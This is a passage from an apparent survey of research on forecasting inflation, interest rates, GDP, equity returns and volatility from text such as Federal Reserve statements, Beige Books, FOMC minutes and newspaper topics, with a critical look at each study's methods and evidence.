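News improves forecasts most when the economy changes quickly, because official statistics are then out of date. In calm periods growth stays near its average, leaving little for any predictor to explain. The gains are not limited to crises, however. News was already improving forecasts of American consumption before the Great Recession, and Adämmer and colleagues found that text improved on forecasts from FRED-MD at various times over two decades. The Dutch gains may look more concentrated in crises because point forecasts of GDP are harder to improve than forecasts of spending or of extreme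 outcomes.

The evidence is thinnest for inflation. Ellingsen and colleagues did not forecast it. The test by Adämmer and colleagues ends in December 2021, six months before US inflation peaked. The Canadian forecasts cover the whole surge but are compared only with a random walk.

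## Forecasting with Federal Reserve text

Studies of news text have tested inflation less than other series, but the Federal Reserve writes about inflation in almost everything it publishes. Its text should also help forecast interest rates, because the people who approve it set the shortest-term rate. Of the four main studies, only Ferreira's uses the usual topic shares to forecast. Researchers at IBM used the average tone of the sentences on each topic, Federal Reserve economists got their forecasting gains from the overall tone of the text, and two economists at the Spanish bank BBVA got theirs from a measure of disagreement.

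### Statement topics in a vector autoregression

Ferreira adds topics from FOMC statements to a small monthly VAR for the United States. The four targets are growth in industrial production, consumer price inflation, the excess bond premium and the shadow rate, an estimate of where the Fed's interest rate would have been if it could fall below zero. The actual rate was near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, so it barely reflects the bond purchases of those years. The data run from September 1998 to February 2020.

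Ferreira estimates between 5 and 50 topics from the 693 paragraphs of the 169 statements and uses the change in each topic's share, standardised, as a predictor for the following month:

Y(t) = B₁·Y(t−1) + … + B₁₃·Y(t−13) + C·X(t−1) + constant + shocks

Y holds the four targets, and X holds all but one of the topic shares, because the shares add up to one. Ferreira calls this model the VAR-teXt. With 45 topics, C contains 44 × 4 = 176 weights, on top of 208 weights on past values and four constants. The first estimation window has only 179 months. A Bayesian prior shrinks the weights on past values, but Ferreira barely constrains the topic weights.

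The forecasting model has no equations for the topics, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. Omitting them also keeps the model consistent with LDA, which assumes that the order of the statements does not matter. An equation in which this month's topics depend on last month's economy would contradict that assumption.

### Letting the topics' uncertainty reach the forecast

The LDA sampler assigns some of a statement's words to different topics each time it runs. Most forecasters average over many draws and then treat the average as if they had observed it. Ferreira keeps the draws separate and estimates the forecasting equation inside the same loop:

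1. Take one draw of the topic assignments and calculate every statement's topic shares from it.
2. Given those shares, draw the sizes of the economic shocks and how they move together.
3. Given the shares and the shocks, draw the weights B and C.
4. Go back to step 1 with a new draw of the topics.

For each forecast date, Ferreira ran 35,000 rounds, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every tenth of the rest. This leaves 3,000 versions of the shares, shocks and weights. Each version produces one simulated future, and together these futures form the forecast distribution.

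Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an equation forecasts growth as 2% minus 0.05 points for each percentage point of a statement devoted to a topic, and that three equally likely draws put the topic's share at 10%, 20% and 30%. The forecasts are 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.5%. Averaging the shares first gives a single forecast of 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points if that is the standard deviation of ordinary shocks. Keeping the three draws adds the variance of their forecasts, 0.17, to the shocks' 0.25, which raises the standard deviation to 0.65 points. The central forecast is the same, but the wider range includes uncertainty about the topic's share.

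Each redrawn topic share varies randomly around its best estimate, so a regression gives it too small a weight. The draws also ignore the economic data, which might help to distinguish likely topic assignments from unlikely ones. Ferreira suggests using these data as a next step, which would require a model that estimates the topics and the economy together.

### What a gain of 10.17 means

Ferreira made 77 out-of-sample forecasts from August 2013 onward, re-estimating everything each month, and compared their log scores with those of the same VAR without text. The differences below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper. The median column shows the median across all ten choices for the number of topics.

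| Target | One month ahead, 45 topics | Three months ahead, 45 topics | Three months ahead, median | Relative RMSE, three months, 45 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.51 | 10.17 | 7.0 | 0.98 |
| Shadow rate | 0.74 | 4.85 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| Excess bond premium | −2.39 | 2.89 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | −1.13 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1.01 |

With 45 topics, the three-month gains for inflation, the shadow rate and the bond premium are statistically significant. The three-month gain for industrial production and all the one-month gains are not significant. The timing of meetings probably explains the difference between the horizons. About half of the Committee's meetings have no meeting in the following month, so when the text hints at the next decision, that decision often comes more than a month later, but always within three months.

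Ferreira writes these gains with a percent sign, but they are differences in the logarithm of a probability density, multiplied by 100, not cuts in the forecast error. A gain of 10.17 is a difference of 0.1017, which means the model with text gave the actual outcomes about 11% more density on average (e^0.1017 = 1.107). The error of the central forecast fell by only 2%.

The two figures are compatible because the log score also depends on how well the forecast range fits the errors. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point but its published ranges are based on 1.5, narrowing the ranges to 1.2 with no other change raises the average log score by 0.098, almost exactly the gain for inflation. Cutting the errors by 2%, with ranges that match them, adds only about 0.02. So most of the gain for inflation probably comes from the shape or width of the distribution. That kind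 of gain is useful to a central bank that publishes ranges, but it hardly helps someone who wants a single number.

It is unclear whether the text improved the forecast ranges. Even a predictor that is pure noise fits some of the past variation, which makes past shocks look smaller and tends to narrow the forecast range. The three-month gain for inflation rises from 3.51 with five topics to 10.17 with 45, with few interruptions. The fine detail of the statements may carry information, or 44 almost unrestricted predictors may have narrowed ranges that were already too wide because the estimation sample included 2008 and the test period was calm. The one-month gains don't rise in the same way, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Replacing the topics with 44 random series would do much to settle the question.

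Ferreira also chose 45 topics by comparing scores from the test period, so 10.17 is the best of ten results. A forecaster choosing the number of topics in 2013 should have expected the median gain, about 7 for inflation and 4 for the shadow rate. All ten versions still beat the plain VAR on both targets at three months. The advantage also holds outside the years of near-zero rates. From December 2015, when the shadow rate equals the Fed's actual rate, the gains with 45 topics are 9.41 for inflation and 5.28 for the rate.

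Excluding the July 2013 spike in the shadow rate from the test gives a fairer picture of typical months, but a central bank using the model that summer would still have had to deal with the consequences.

### Adding 130 economic series

A VAR with four series is a weak benchmark, so Ferreira added the topics to a dynamic factor model that summarises the 128 FRED-MD series, the shadow rate and the bond premium with seven factors. Each run took weeks, so Ferreira tried only 20 and 45 topics.

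With 45 topics, the three-month gain for inflation was 10.29, about the same as before, and industrial production now gained 4.07. The shadow rate lost 0.78, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ferreira attributes this to the rate entering this model as a monthly change. Forecasts improved for 104 of the 130 series, significantly at the 10% level for 53 of them, and got significantly worse for only six. This result is more favourable to text than that of Kalamara and colleagues, who found that newspaper text added little to a factor model, but the same doubt remains about what narrowed the ranges.

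Treasury yields are an exception. The three-month gains for the one-, five- and ten-year yields were −0.03, 0.78 and 0.15, and none was significant. Bond traders read the statement within seconds of its release, so a month later it may add little to a forecast of yields.

### A transformer fed with topics

IBM researchers Emami, Dang and colleagues (2023) reported much better results for yields in *Modality-aware Transformer for Financial Time series Forecasting*. They forecast US Treasury yields with maturities of 2, 5, 10 and 30 years, using FOMC statements and Beige Books from 1999 to 2022. Their model is a transformer, a neural network built around attention, which is a calculation that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Language models use attention to weigh earlier words, and this model uses it to weigh earlier months and different topics.

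The researchers process the text in three steps before passing it to the network. First, they split every document into sentences. BERTopic then groups the sentences by meaning into topics such as "workers, labor, wage" and "oil, gas, drilling". Finally, FinBERT, the financial tone classifier, scores each sentence, and the researchers average the scores by topic. Each month then has one tone score per topic, which doesn't reflect how much of the text covers that topic. For example, a Beige Book with one gloomy sentence about oil gets the same oil score as one with fifty equally gloomy sentences about it.

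The numerical data are monthly averages of the yields and of series such as unemployment, retail sales, house prices and the oil price. The network keeps text and numbers in two separate streams and uses attention in four places.

**Across features.** Within each stream the network gives every series a raw score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax:

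weight of series i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^score over all series)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three topics become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three topics have a tone of −0.5 this month, they enter the next stage as −0.33, −0.12 and −0.05. The researchers present these weights as a guide to which topics drive the forecast.

**Across months within a stream.** The network looks back over nine months and calculates

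attention = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)·V

Here Q, K and V (query, key and value) are three transformed copies of the same nine months of data, and d is the number of columns in K. The product Q·Kᵀ measures how well each pair of months matches. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is a weighted average of V.

Attention between the streams uses the same formula, except that Q comes from one stream and K and V come from the other. When the model processes the economic figures for June, it can thus give heavy weight to the text from April, if documents from two months earlier tended to be informative in the training data.

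The last part of the network uses the yield's own history as the attention query (Q) to draw on the text and numerical streams. It then forecasts one month at a time, feeding each forecast into the next.

The comparison models were four other transformers (the original design, Informer, Reformer and Autoformer) and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression related to the LASSO. The table gives the new model's mean squared error, then that of the best comparison model.

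| Yield | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 0.69 against 0.78 | 0.67 against 0.73 | 0.72 against 0.66 |
| 5-year | 0.49 against 0.54 | 0.61 against 0.75 | 0.75 against 0.82 |
| 10-year | 0.58 against 0.67 | 0.78 against 0.86 | 1.08 against 1.13 |
| 30-year | 0.74 against 0.89 | 0.90 against 1.12 | 1.26 against 1.36 |

The new model has the lowest error in eleven of the twelve comparisons on this test, which supports Emami and colleagues' conclusion that their way of handling several kinds of data works better than the alternatives.

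Emami and colleagues compare network architectures, giving every model the same topic scores and economic series, so their table does not show whether the Fed's text improves forecasts. They do not report results for the same network without the text, which would measure what the text adds. Their one extra comparison is with a linear regression on tone scores from word lists, which also uses the text. A neural network can learn to ignore its text input, and the errors would then look much the same.

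The comparison also lacks a no-change forecast, which the errors suggest would have been much more accurate. If the errors are in percentage points, the mean squared error of 0.58 for the ten-year yield means a typical miss of about 0.76 points one month ahead. The monthly average of that yield rarely moves by more than half a point in a month. If the researchers also divided the yields by their standard deviation, the miss in points is probably larger.

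The errors across horizons point to the same conclusion. For the two-year yield, the new model's errors are 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 at one, three and six months, but a forecast that starts from the latest yield should be much more accurate at one month than at six. The elastic net missed the ten-year yield by more than two points on average at every horizon, which would be unlikely if last month's yield were among the inputs.

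The sample is also very small for a network of this kind. It covers 288 months over 24 years, and the researchers used 70% (about 200 months) for training, 15% (about 43) for tuning and 15% for testing. If the split follows the calendar, the test runs from about June 2019 to December 2022, a period with one collapse in yields followed by one sharp rise. For six-month forecasts, those 43 months contain only seven separate periods.

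One of the listed topics has the words "covid19, prepandemic, cases". On a calendar split the training months end in 2015, so BERTopic must have been fitted to text from later periods. A forecaster in 2019 could not have had that topic. Fitting the topic model to the whole archive leaks later information, in addition to any leak from what the pretrained language models had learned.

### The Beige Book: tone forecasts, topics explain

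The Federal Reserve Board's Beige Book study, unlike the IBM study, centers on comparing the same equation with and without the text. Du and colleagues scored each issue with FinBERT and regressed quarterly GDP growth on the quarter's last score, the previous quarter's growth and other indicators. Their main sample covers 159 quarters, from the second quarter of 1980 to the end of 2019.

The scores are mostly below zero because the Beige Book uses cautious language. When the equation includes only the score and last quarter's growth, the score's coefficient is 3.44 (standard error 0.84), so an issue that scores 0.1 higher goes with annualised growth about a third of a percentage point higher in the same quarter. Adding the gap between long and short interest rates, a newspaper tone index and the Survey of Professional Forecasters lowers the coefficient to 2.51 (standard error 0.96), but it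 remains significant. The Beige Book equation explains 23.3% of the variation in growth, compared with 23.7% when newspaper tone replaces the Beige Book score.

Forecasting the next quarter is harder. The coefficient is 2.67 when controlling for last quarter's growth and 1.54 (standard error 1.02) with all the controls. Du and colleagues suggest that professional forecasts and newspaper coverage already reflect the Beige Book's information, which seems likely, since forecasters and journalists can read it.

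The results are more striking for recessions. Here the researchers used a logistic regression, which models the odds that the current quarter belongs to a recession:

log(probability / (1 − probability)) = a + b·(last quarter's growth) + c·(Beige Book tone)

The estimate of c is −28.7. A score that is 0.1 lower therefore raises the log-odds of recession by 2.87, which multiplies the odds by e^2.87, or about 18. A 5% probability of recession would become 48%. The probability stays low as long as the score is above −0.7 and climbs steeply below that. The Beige Book score also helps predict recessions one quarter ahead, and its coefficient remains significant when all the other indicators are included.

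A switch that sharp is easy to find in a sample with only five recessions, and some of the estimates look overfitted. In the next-quarter equation that includes every indicator, a more optimistic growth forecast from professional forecasters raises the estimated probability of a recession, which makes no economic sense. The out-of-sample recession test begins in 2020 and contains one recession, which was obvious without a model by April of that year.

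Du and colleagues tested the GDP growth nowcasts on the quarters after 2019. The table gives the RMSE of the equation with the Beige Book score relative to the same equation without it, for four different test start dates.

| Other predictors | From 2020Q1 | From 2020Q2 | From 2020Q3 | From 2020Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's growth | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Growth, yield gap, newspaper tone, survey | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

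The ratios are all below one, which is encouraging. But the longest test covers 22 quarters, and only the first two ratios in the top row are significant at the 10% level. Against the full set of rivals, the gain of 5% to 11% could be due to chance.

The study also reports regional results, which would be hard to get from newspapers. Across the twelve Federal Reserve districts from 2002 to 2023, a district whose chapter was more positive grew faster that year, with a coefficient of 1.05 (standard error 0.41) after removing differences between districts and between years. Without the adjustment for years, the tone of the other eleven chapters had a larger coefficient than the district's own, 3.09 against 1.38. Official figures for local output come out late, so a newly published chapter could help show where growth is weak. Du and colleagues applied the equation to 2025 and estimated the weakest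 growth in Minneapolis, Dallas, Richmond, Philadelphia and New York. However, these regressions relate tone to growth in the same year, and nobody has tested how accurate they are as forecasts.

Du and colleagues fitted LDA separately to the positive and negative text from each of several selected periods. They looked for a peak in coherence between 4 and 10 topics, then adjusted the number by hand until the topics looked distinct. In 1972–74 the negative topics included fuel and energy prices and raw materials. In 2007–08 they included commercial real estate and another topic on property, loans and credit quality. Commercial real estate appeared again in 2023–24, along with manufacturing and price increases.

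This helps readers see how one slump differed from another, but none of these topics was used in an equation. They couldn't have been used directly, because each period has its own model and so no single "real estate" series runs from 1972 to 2024. The researchers also chose the periods knowing which ones had been recessions. A study that combined the two approaches would be more informative than either. It would measure tone for each Beige Book topic, as the IBM team did, and compare a simple equation with and without it, as the Fed economists did with overall tone.

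### Disagreement in the minutes

Neither the Committee's statements nor the Beige Book shows how much its members disagreed, which may limit their value. A statement gives the Committee's agreed position, and the Beige Book comes out before the members meet. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) used GPT-4 to measure differences of opinion about inflation in meeting transcripts, minutes and statements. The transcripts and minutes showed a range of views, almost all of which the final statements left out.

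Votes can conceal disagreement within the Federal Open Market Committee, because members who have argued against a decision often vote for it. Tsang and Yang (2023) built an index of this "hidden dissent" in *Agree to Disagree*. They trained a deep-learning model to recognise the language of members who formally dissented and applied it to what members said in meetings. A second model estimates the index from the minutes.

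Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested whether this index improves forecasts of how bad or good growth could be. Their target is average GDP growth over the next four quarters, and they forecast 19 quantiles of it, from the 5% to the 95%. Economists call the lower end of such a forecast growth-at-risk. For each quantile the equation is

quantile of future growth = constant + β·(current growth) + γ·(financial conditions) + Γ·(123 FRED-MD series) + δ·(text measure)

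The researchers measured financial conditions with a Chicago Fed index that rises when credit is tight, and ran the equation with and without it. A ridge penalty shrinks the 123 weights in Γ but not δ. The test covers 70 overlapping four-quarter periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026, which amount to about twenty independent observations.

Ortiz and Rodrigo wrote down the design, the penalties and two main tests before producing any forecasts. They also tried several other measures from the minutes, including the share of the discussion about growth, which is the closest measure here to a topic share. They used the length of the minutes as a placebo. The table shows the percentage reduction in the quantile score from adding each measure, so a negative figure means the forecast got worse.

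| Measure added | All quantiles | Low (5–25%) | Middle (30–70%) | High (75–95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | 4.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Hidden dissent, with financial conditions already included | 5.9 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Committee's stated balance of risks | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of discussion about growth | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Length of the minutes | −1.0 | −3.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
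| Financial conditions | 0.7 | 16.1 | −3.9 | −2.7 |

Adding the share of the Committee's discussion that is about growth made every part of the forecast worse, and the overall harm was slightly greater than from adding the placebo. That share contains little information beyond the 123 series, but the amount by which members differ seems to add some, mostly in the middle of the distribution.

The hidden dissent index is at best a supplement for forecasting the risk of low growth. Tight credit is the main warning sign, with a gain of 16.1%. The index adds another 4.5%, but this gain comes at the 20% and 25% quantiles, and the forecast of the 5% quantile gets slightly worse. When the equation also includes the professional forecasters' consensus, the remaining gain for the low quantiles is no longer significant, and about half of it comes from a single period in 2008.

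The index seems to correct the professional consensus forecast. On average, the consensus was 0.5 percentage points too low when hidden dissent was above its median and 0.7 points too high when it was below. Ortiz and Rodrigo think that committee members disagree about how to read the data, and that their disagreement indicates which way the standard reading is wrong. Adding the consensus to the equation raises the index's gain in the middle quantiles to 12.6%.

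They had also predicted that the gain would be larger in periods of stress. It was smaller, 3.7% against 5.3% in other quarters, although the difference is not significant. The index did not improve forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead, and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, it raised the loss in the middle quantiles by 1% to 3%. Ferreira's statement topics, by contrast, improved forecasts of inflation but not, in the small VAR, of output. The horizons and methods differ, so this contrast may not be meaningful, but it is a reason to test Fed documents separately before pooling them.

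Several findings should lower confidence in the main result. The two tests fixed in advance pass only narrowly after Holm's correction, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.045. Applying the ridge penalty to the index, as to the other series, reduces the overall gain from 4.1% to 0.03%. Ortiz and Rodrigo reply that a penalty tuned for 123 overlapping series will shrink any single predictor's coefficient too much. Their argument is good for the middle quantiles, where simple regressions with no penalty give the same gain of about 5.5%, but not for the low quantiles, where the simple regression shows no gain.

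Over the 41 periods that the transcripts cover, Tsang and Yang's scores of spoken disagreement made the forecasts worse, while the index from the minutes improved them by 3.8%. This is surprising because the minutes index is an estimate of the transcript index. Ortiz and Rodrigo take the result to mean that the Committee's choice of which disagreements to record is itself informative. They may be right, but luck could produce the same pattern, and 41 overlapping periods are too few to tell.

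### What using the index in real time would take

Ortiz and Rodrigo addressed two of the usual timing problems. When they rebuilt the economic data as it stood at each forecast date, the overall gain fell only slightly, from 4.1% to 3.8%. With financial conditions included, the gain for the low quantiles was 4.1%, or 4.9% when current growth was also measured with the data available at the time.

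They were also careful to use only minutes from meetings in the quarter before the one whose growth enters the equation. For example, a forecast that starts from growth in the third quarter of 2026 had to wait for BEA's first estimate in late October. By then the Fed had released the minutes of the July and September meetings, but the rule would allow only minutes from the April to June meetings. A professional forecaster could use the newer minutes and might do better.

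Tsang and Yang trained the model behind the index on votes from 1976 to 2018, so the score for the 2009 minutes depends partly on how members voted and what they said over the next nine years. Ortiz and Rodrigo state this limitation in their supplement but do not correct for it. The leak of later information is indirect because the model learned from votes, not GDP. But dissents after 2009 were partly about how strong the recovery would be, and the model may have learned to associate certain wording with those dissents, which would put some of that later knowledge into the earlier scores.

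A real-time version would retrain the model for every forecast date using only data that was public by then. Votes are available at once, but the Fed releases transcripts about five years late, so a forecaster at the end of 2007 could have used transcripts only up to about 2001. Training on much less material would make the index noisier, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

Anyone using the index would also need to watch for changes in how the Fed writes. After committee members learned in 1993 that the public would read their transcripts, the average of the minutes index fell from 0.40 to 0.23, though the economy had not become any easier to agree about. The two versions of the index also diverged, and their correlation from meeting to meeting was only 0.45 between 2008 and 2018. A new house style for the minutes, like the one Warsh has already imposed on the statement,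 could move the index just as abruptly.

The forecasts made from 2019 onward, about two dozen of the 70, use minutes written after the last training vote. Scoring them separately would be the quickest way to check whether the index works without being trained on later votes, though several cover the pandemic and they overlap heavily.

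## Forecasting stock returns, yields and volatility

Share prices should already reflect what traders have read, so a topic can predict returns only in special cases. Traders may be slow to absorb the news. The news may also make investors nervous, so that they hold shares only at prices low enough for them to expect a higher return later. In that case the topic predicts returns even though everybody has understood the news.

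These explanations are hard to tell apart. In *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, headlines about a company from more than three years earlier still helped to predict its share returns. Traders surely react to news faster than that. Probably either the old headlines identify lasting features of the company that go with higher returns, or the language model that processed them already contained information about how the company later fared.

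### How large a gain to expect

Forecasters of share returns usually predict the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills. The standard benchmark is the historical mean, which forecasts next month's premium as the average of all earlier months. The out-of-sample R² compares the two sets of squared errors:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the historical mean's squared errors)

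In an invented example, the historical mean is 0.5% and the premium turns out to be 2%, −3% and 1% in the next three months. The squared errors of the historical mean add up to 14.75. Those of a topic model that forecast 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.5% add up to 13.77, so its R² is 1 − 13.77/14.75 = 6.6%, even though it never forecast a negative premium. A negative R² means that the historical mean did better. The relative RMSE is √(1 − R²), here 0.97.

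A small R² can be worth a lot of money. For an investor who moves between shares and Treasury bills according to the forecast, the monthly Sharpe ratio is roughly

√((S² + R²) / (1 − R²))

where S is the ratio from simply holding shares. Holding the S&P 500 from 1999 to 2018 gave an annual ratio of 0.46, which is 0.133 a month. An R² of 0.5% would raise the annual ratio to about 0.52, and an R² of 2% would raise it to 0.68. At 6.5% it reaches 1.03. The formula ignores trading costs and limits on borrowing, but it shows why half a percent is notable and why 6.5% should make a reader look for a mistake or a lucky sample.

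### One hundred topics and a switching rule

Adämmer and Schüssler (2019), two of the three economists who wrote the tail-risk study, reported a gain of exactly that size in *Forecasting the Equity Premium*. They collected articles that mention the economy from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. They estimated a correlated topic model with 100 topics on the articles from June 1980 to December 1995, then kept the model fixed and used it to measure each topic's monthly share from 1996 to 2018.

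A separate regression for each topic then forecast next month's premium from that topic's share this month. Adämmer and Schüssler combined the 100 forecasts in two ways. They averaged all of them, which is stable but slow to adapt, and they used only the topic with the smallest errors so far, which adapts faster but can easily pick a topic that did well by chance. Each month, a switching rule selected whichever combination had done better recently. To give recent errors more weight, the rule multiplied each past squared error by δ once for every month of its age. With δ = 0.8, an error from a year earlier counts only 7% as much as the latest one. The rule also reset δ each month to the value between 0.40 and 1.00 that would have worked best up to then.

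The test covers the 240 months from January 1999 to December 2018.

| Forecast | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Average of all 100 topics | 0.79% |
| Best single topic so far | 2.42% |
| Switching between the two | 6.52% |
| Switching, three geopolitical topics only | 6.71% |
| Switching, three economic topics only | 1.87% |
| Switching, all six of those topics | 9.35% |

The 6.52% reduction in mean squared error is highly significant (p = 0.003), but it looks modest in percentage points, as the typical forecast error fell from 4.23 to 4.09. When Adämmer and Schüssler combined the news forecast with each of 15 established predictors, such as the dividend yield, the best combination always put at least 85% of the weight on news.

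Most of the gain came in the months when the rule relied on a single topic, which was always the same one. Its most probable words include "west", "german" and "east", and Adämmer and Schüssler labelled it "East/West Germany". West Germany had ceased to exist more than eight years before the test began. To find out what news the topic reflected, they fitted new topic models to the articles from the two recessions in the test and looked for topics with similar words. Five of the six closest were about foreign affairs, especially Russia, China and Israel. Even the closest shared only about 30 of its 100 top words with the German topic, so the match is loose.

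The R² of 6.52% depends on one oddly named topic and on a rule for when to trust it. The R² turns negative when δ is fixed near 1, so that old errors count almost as much as new ones. Adämmer and Schüssler argue that they need no correction for multiple testing because their method produces a single forecast each month. This is a good answer to the concern about searching through 100 topics, but it doesn't address their choices in designing the rule. The results were, however, similar with 75, 125 or 150 topics.

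The comparison between geopolitical and economic news is weaker evidence. Adämmer and Schüssler acknowledge that they chose the six topics in hindsight, because the method had picked them most often during the test. They also counted "oil market" as geopolitical and "commodity markets" as economic, though these labels could have been reversed. With LDA in place of the correlated model, the geopolitical topics still did better, but by 3.98% to 0.57%.

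The forecasts beat the historical mean in the 92 months when shares did worse than Treasury bills, but not in the other 148. A forecaster who always predicted slightly lower returns than the historical mean would show the same pattern, so the split alone is weak evidence of skill. The overall R² is better evidence, and it was about the same in recessions (6.35%) as in expansions (6.55%).

Trading costs reduce the profits but do not eliminate them. Adämmer and Schüssler simulated an investor who held between −50% and 150% of the portfolio in shares and paid 0.5% of the value of every trade. Costs cut the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.94 to 0.73, compared with 0.46 for holding shares throughout. They also cut the certainty-equivalent return, the safe return the investor would find equally attractive, from 9.0% to 6.5% a year. At 0.5% per trade, a loss of 2.5 points implies the investor traded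 about five times the value of the portfolio every year. Half a percent is a high charge for an S&P 500 fund, so costs are probably not the main reason to doubt the profits.

### Does it last?

Within a year, Adämmer and Schüssler (2020) had weakened their claim about geopolitical news, describing it in the abstract of the published article as "at times more valuable" than economic news. According to a summary of the article by Research Features, this is because the geopolitical topics were especially strong from 1999 to 2006, a period that includes the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq war.

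Nobody seems to have published a re-run of the switching strategy on data from after 2018. The closest later test is *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2023), which applied seeded LDA to seven million *New York Times* articles spanning 160 years and re-estimated the model every month on the latest ten years of articles. In seeded LDA, the researcher supplies a few words for each topic and the model finds the words that occur with them. Because the seed words are fixed, the "war" topic stays about war even as its other words change, which avoids much of the trouble that re-estimating topics usually causes.

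War was the strongest predictor of the 14 topics. Over the whole history, a rise of one standard deviation in war coverage was associated with an annualised premium 3.8 percentage points higher in the following month, which is consistent with investors demanding higher returns when they fear a disaster. The out-of-sample R² values are much smaller than 6.52%. War's was 0.17% from 1881 to 2019 and 1.35% from 2000 to 2019, and the topic predicted returns poorly from 1910 to 1930 and again in the 1990s. An index built from all 14 topics reached 2.23% in the last twenty years but was negative over the full period.

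These numbers are respectable, given that 40 well-known predictors averaged −1.01%. But they aren't independent support for the German topic, because the samples share 19 of the 20 recent years and one newspaper. Hirshleifer and colleagues note that Bybee, Kelly and Su, by contrast, found that their own news topics had little power to predict the market as a whole.

The 2023 draft also reports that war coverage predicts lower returns on short-term government bonds and higher returns on risky corporate bonds. The version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2025) still reports the 1.35% figure, but its title now refers only to the stock market.

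Predictors of the equity premium tend to perform poorly after they are published. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 variables from 26 papers on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third had lost their significance even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. Some of the original results were presumably luck, and journals are more likely to publish a lucky result than a failed one. Other predictors may have worked until investors read about them and traded on them.

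Adämmer and Schüssler's article appeared in 2020, so the 71 months from January 2021 to November 2026 would provide a clean test. With a single predictor, the t-statistic is about √(n × R² / (1 − R²)), where n is the number of months. If the true R² were 6.52%, 71 months would give a t-statistic of about 2.2, enough to distinguish the R² from zero. If it were 1.35%, the t-statistic would be only 1.0, and reaching significance would take more than 23 years of data. A re-run could therefore show fairly soon if the large gain was not real, but it could not settle whether a small gain exists.

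### Reacting to the minutes is not forecasting yields

Text can move a market even when it doesn't help to forecast that market. *Embracing the Future* (Guerrieri D’Amati and Hassall, 2026) measures how Treasury yields respond when the Fed releases its minutes. The study fitted a structural topic model with 12 topics to about 43,000 sentences from the minutes of 1997 to 2023. Each sentence was given a tone score (1 for hawkish, 0 for neutral, −1 for dovish) and marked as being about the future or not. A document's scores are averages over all its sentences. In the average for future inflation, a hawkish sentence about the future that is 60% about inflation counts as 0.6, and a sentence about the past counts as 0.

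The study compared these scores with the change in yields from 10 minutes before each of 210 releases to 50 minutes after. When the language about future inflation was one standard deviation more hawkish, the two-year yield rose by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the five-year by 0.6 and the ten-year by 0.5. A rise of 0.8 basis points lowers the value of a million dollars of two-year notes by about $150.

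Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall measure how yields react to the Fed's minutes. Nobody outside the Fed has the text at 1:50 p.m., and by 2:50 p.m., when anyone can score it, yields have already moved. A forecast would have to use today's minutes to predict yields tomorrow or next month, which they don't attempt. They also estimated the topics once on the whole period, with the unemployment rate and other economic data as inputs. That is reasonable for measuring a reaction but would introduce look-ahead bias into a forecast.

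The result needs some caution even as a measure of reaction. The regressions include 24 text scores, and 24 random series would produce an average R² of 24/209, or 11%, on 210 releases. The reported R² is only 4% to 6%, which is less than noise would produce unless the researchers adjusted it for the number of predictors. Their confidence intervals come from redrawing the topic shares, so they seem to leave out the ordinary uncertainty of having only 210 releases. However, the inflation result held up with only three topics and was fairly stable over time.

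More hawkish language about future interest rates went with lower five- and ten-year yields. Guerrieri D'Amati and Hassall attribute this to traders having expected even more hawkish language, particularly in the years when the Fed's rate was near zero. Topic scores can mislead forecasters because they measure only the text, and yields respond to how the text differs from what traders expected.

Neither Ferreira nor the IBM researchers, who did forecast yields, showed that Fed text improves the forecasts.

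### Volatility

Volatility, the size of price movements regardless of direction, is much easier to predict than returns. A day of large swings usually leads to another, and traders can't remove the pattern by buying or selling shares, because it doesn't tell them which way prices will go. Researchers measure a day's volatility by its realised variance, the sum of the squared returns over short intervals. Three five-minute returns of 0.2%, −0.1% and 0.3% give 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. The standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model:

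RV(next day) = a + b₁·RV(today) + b₂·RV(average of last 5 days) + b₃·RV(average of last 22 days) + error

Volatility's persistence helps the benchmark too, so text has to improve on a forecast that is already fairly good. Text also has to add information beyond the implied volatility in option prices, which reflects what traders expect over the coming weeks.

Gentini and Nakane (2026), in *NEWS IV*, combined all three sources for Brazil. They took the headline and first paragraph of 678,616 articles from the business newspaper *Valor Econômico* and estimated 40 LDA topics on those published up to December 2020. They gave a random forest the topics, implied variance and realised variance, each as a daily value and as 5-day and 22-day averages, making 126 predictors in total. The test covers 475 trading days in 2021 and 2022 for a stock-index fund and five large companies.

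One day ahead, the model did about as well as HAR. At 22 days, its mean squared error was on average 58% lower than HAR's across the six assets and 69% lower across the five companies, so it was almost no lower for the index fund.

The 58% cut is very large, and not all of it can be credited to the topics. Gentini and Nakane found that a random forest did not help when it had only the HAR variables, so the method alone doesn't explain the cut. But their comparison with HAR adds topics and implied volatility together. To separate the two, they measured how much each contributed to the forest's fit, and topics mattered more at longer horizons. However, topics make up 120 of the 126 predictors, and a group that large gains some importance just from being available so often. The test also covers only about 21 separate 22-day periods, and the companies are two banks, two metal producers and an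 oil company, which tend to have bad months at the same time. Running the same forest without the topics would be a much better test of their contribution.

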